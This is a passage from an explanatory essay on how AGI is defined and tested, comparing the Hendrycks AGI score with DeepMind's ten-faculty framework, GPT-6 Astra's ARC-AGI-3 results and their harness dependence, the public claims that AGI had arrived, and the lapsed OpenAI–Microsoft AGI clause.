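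A score of 100 is a stricter standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires mastery of everything on the list, from calculus to spotting a wrong note, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that by "well-educated" they mean more than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short. But the list leaves out physical skills, and its examples are all in English.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

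Google DeepMind's framework, published in March 2026, compares AI systems with real adults instead of an imagined one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier proposals, including the AGI score, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

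They propose this procedure:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

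The result is a profile of ten percentages. Burnell and colleagues don't add them up or set a pass mark. They do say that a system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median in all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample".

That holds for each faculty separately, but the share of people whom the system beats at everything may be much smaller. Suppose it is just above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, it would beat only (1/2)^10 of them at everything, or about one person in a thousand. If the faculties were perfectly correlated, it would beat half. Human abilities are correlated, but not perfectly, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties must outperform at least 90 per cent of people at everything, because at most 1 per cent match or beat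 it in each faculty. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

| Choice | AGI score | DeepMind framework |
|---|---|---|
| List of abilities | Ten, from one theory of human intelligence | Ten, from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Weights | 10 per cent each | None between faculties, but testers must combine tasks within each |
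| Comparison group | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A sample of adults who have finished secondary school |
| Threshold | 100 per cent | No pass mark |

The comparison group affects the result as much as the weights do. A system that outperforms 60 per cent of secondary-school graduates in reasoning might outperform only 20 per cent of engineers. Burnell and colleagues chose adults with some education because many useful abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. That reason is sensible, but it comes from their view of what AGI should be able to do, and they could not have derived it from measurement.

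Both lists also describe how people think, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently. Burnell and colleagues agree that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point. They did not list creativity as a separate faculty, partly because people disagree about whether something truly new is any good. Their framework would test some of the abilities behind a good joke, such as producing many different ideas, but not whether the joke itself is good.

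Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* expresses more confidence that a serious weakness in one faculty shows a lack of human-like generality than that strong scores guarantee success at real work. Nobody has yet established how well the ten scores predict job performance, so the paper recommends testing a system on the actual work before using it. It also reports large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google invited the public to help fill these gaps through a contest on Kaggle. The paper's three sample profiles describe hypothetical systems.

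### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

The most prominent claim so far that a system had reached AGI came in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes its evaluation of the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the test, a system plays turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. A program records which levels the system completes and how many actions it takes, then compares these with human play.

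Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 25, 30, 41 and 90 actions, and three others give up. The baseline is 30 actions, and the three who gave up don't affect it. Beating the baseline therefore means using fewer actions than a typical player who completed the level, and that player may be better than a typical person.

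Astra's score depended on its harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context-management tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

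The harness affected Astra's score more than OpenAI's reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model can think. Across six effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, but never below 96.7 per cent with the adapter. With the adapter and the highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of game levels. This result went against ARC Prize's prediction that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

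OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's approach. A person playing the game remembers why she made her last move without writing it down, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that the human players never had. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a system with all its built-in parts, since customers will use it that way. They admit the drawback that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with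 a calculator.

ARC Prize also has reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores, which measure different things. Some news reports mixed them up by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did this. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

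ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, and its main reason applies to either score. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with in the real world. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, several months before Astra achieved a near-perfect score, it warned that such a score would not prove AGI. That is evidence against any suspicion that it raised its standard after a model had met it.

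### "AGI has arrived"

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted at the launch on 3 September that people would look back on this period as the time when someone created AGI. He added, "I think it might be about this model." In a later interview he said that he personally thought "we're there". On 8 September, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had declared that "AGI has arrived".

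Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell's article mentions that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang had made the same announcement before. These facts are a reason to ask what evidence the two men relied on, though they don't show that the claim was wrong.

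The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to answer that question on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards.

The results were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra got 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These percentages are hard to combine into a verdict, because a score of 41 per cent could be far above or far below what an educated adult would get.

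Other evidence was missing or came from different systems. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had also announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. As AGI Society observes, when abilities are spread across several systems, any one system may not have them all. If those abilities were counted together, a company could claim general intelligence for a collection of specialised systems.

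The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. One advantage is that they chose this threshold before anyone knew how Astra would perform. But someone who thinks the two hardest tasks are essential could reasonably demand all ten, and someone who cares only about office work could ignore several. The AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

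Later coverage did not resolve the disagreement. By the time Live Science published its article, OpenAI had dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Live Science reports that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize instead attributes the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to retained reasoning and condensed histories.

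The two sides mostly accepted the same numbers. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. Another week of testing on the same games would not have changed anyone's mind, since the score was already almost perfect. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and did not think a set of puzzle games could establish that. Brockman was making a personal judgment about Astra's place in history.

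### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major shareholders, once planned to have people decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the plan to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" through Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined.

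OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted a standard that was easier to measure. According to a report by The Information, quoted by Willison, their 2023 agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a standard because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The agreement's standard was also open to dispute, since a system may be capable of generating profits that it hasn't yet generated.

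In October 2025 the companies added human judges. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's confirmation or 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

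That arrangement has probably ended. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new agreement that keeps its licence in force until 2032 but makes it non-exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the end of the clause is an inference. Willison draws it cautiously, and an independent analyst reads the wording the same way (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The panel therefore seems to have had nothing left to decide when Brockman made his claim four months later.

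If the clause had survived and OpenAI had formally declared AGI, the panel could have gathered evidence that the published scores didn't provide. Its members might have questioned Astra freely, set it several undisclosed jobs of the kind Ng proposes, or checked whether it remembered on Friday what they had taught it on Monday. That would have filled some of the gaps the AGI Society found.

The panel would still have needed a definition. Suppose Astra could do most office jobs well but forgot each day's instructions overnight. Members who applied OpenAI's charter might have accepted it as AGI, while members who applied Hendrycks and colleagues' standard would have rejected it, even if they all agreed on what it had done. Another panel might also have reached a different verdict, just as the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed. Parties to a contract can accept that risk because they agree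 beforehand to be bound by the result. Brockman, Huang and ARC Prize had made no such agreement, so they could still have disputed a panel's verdict.
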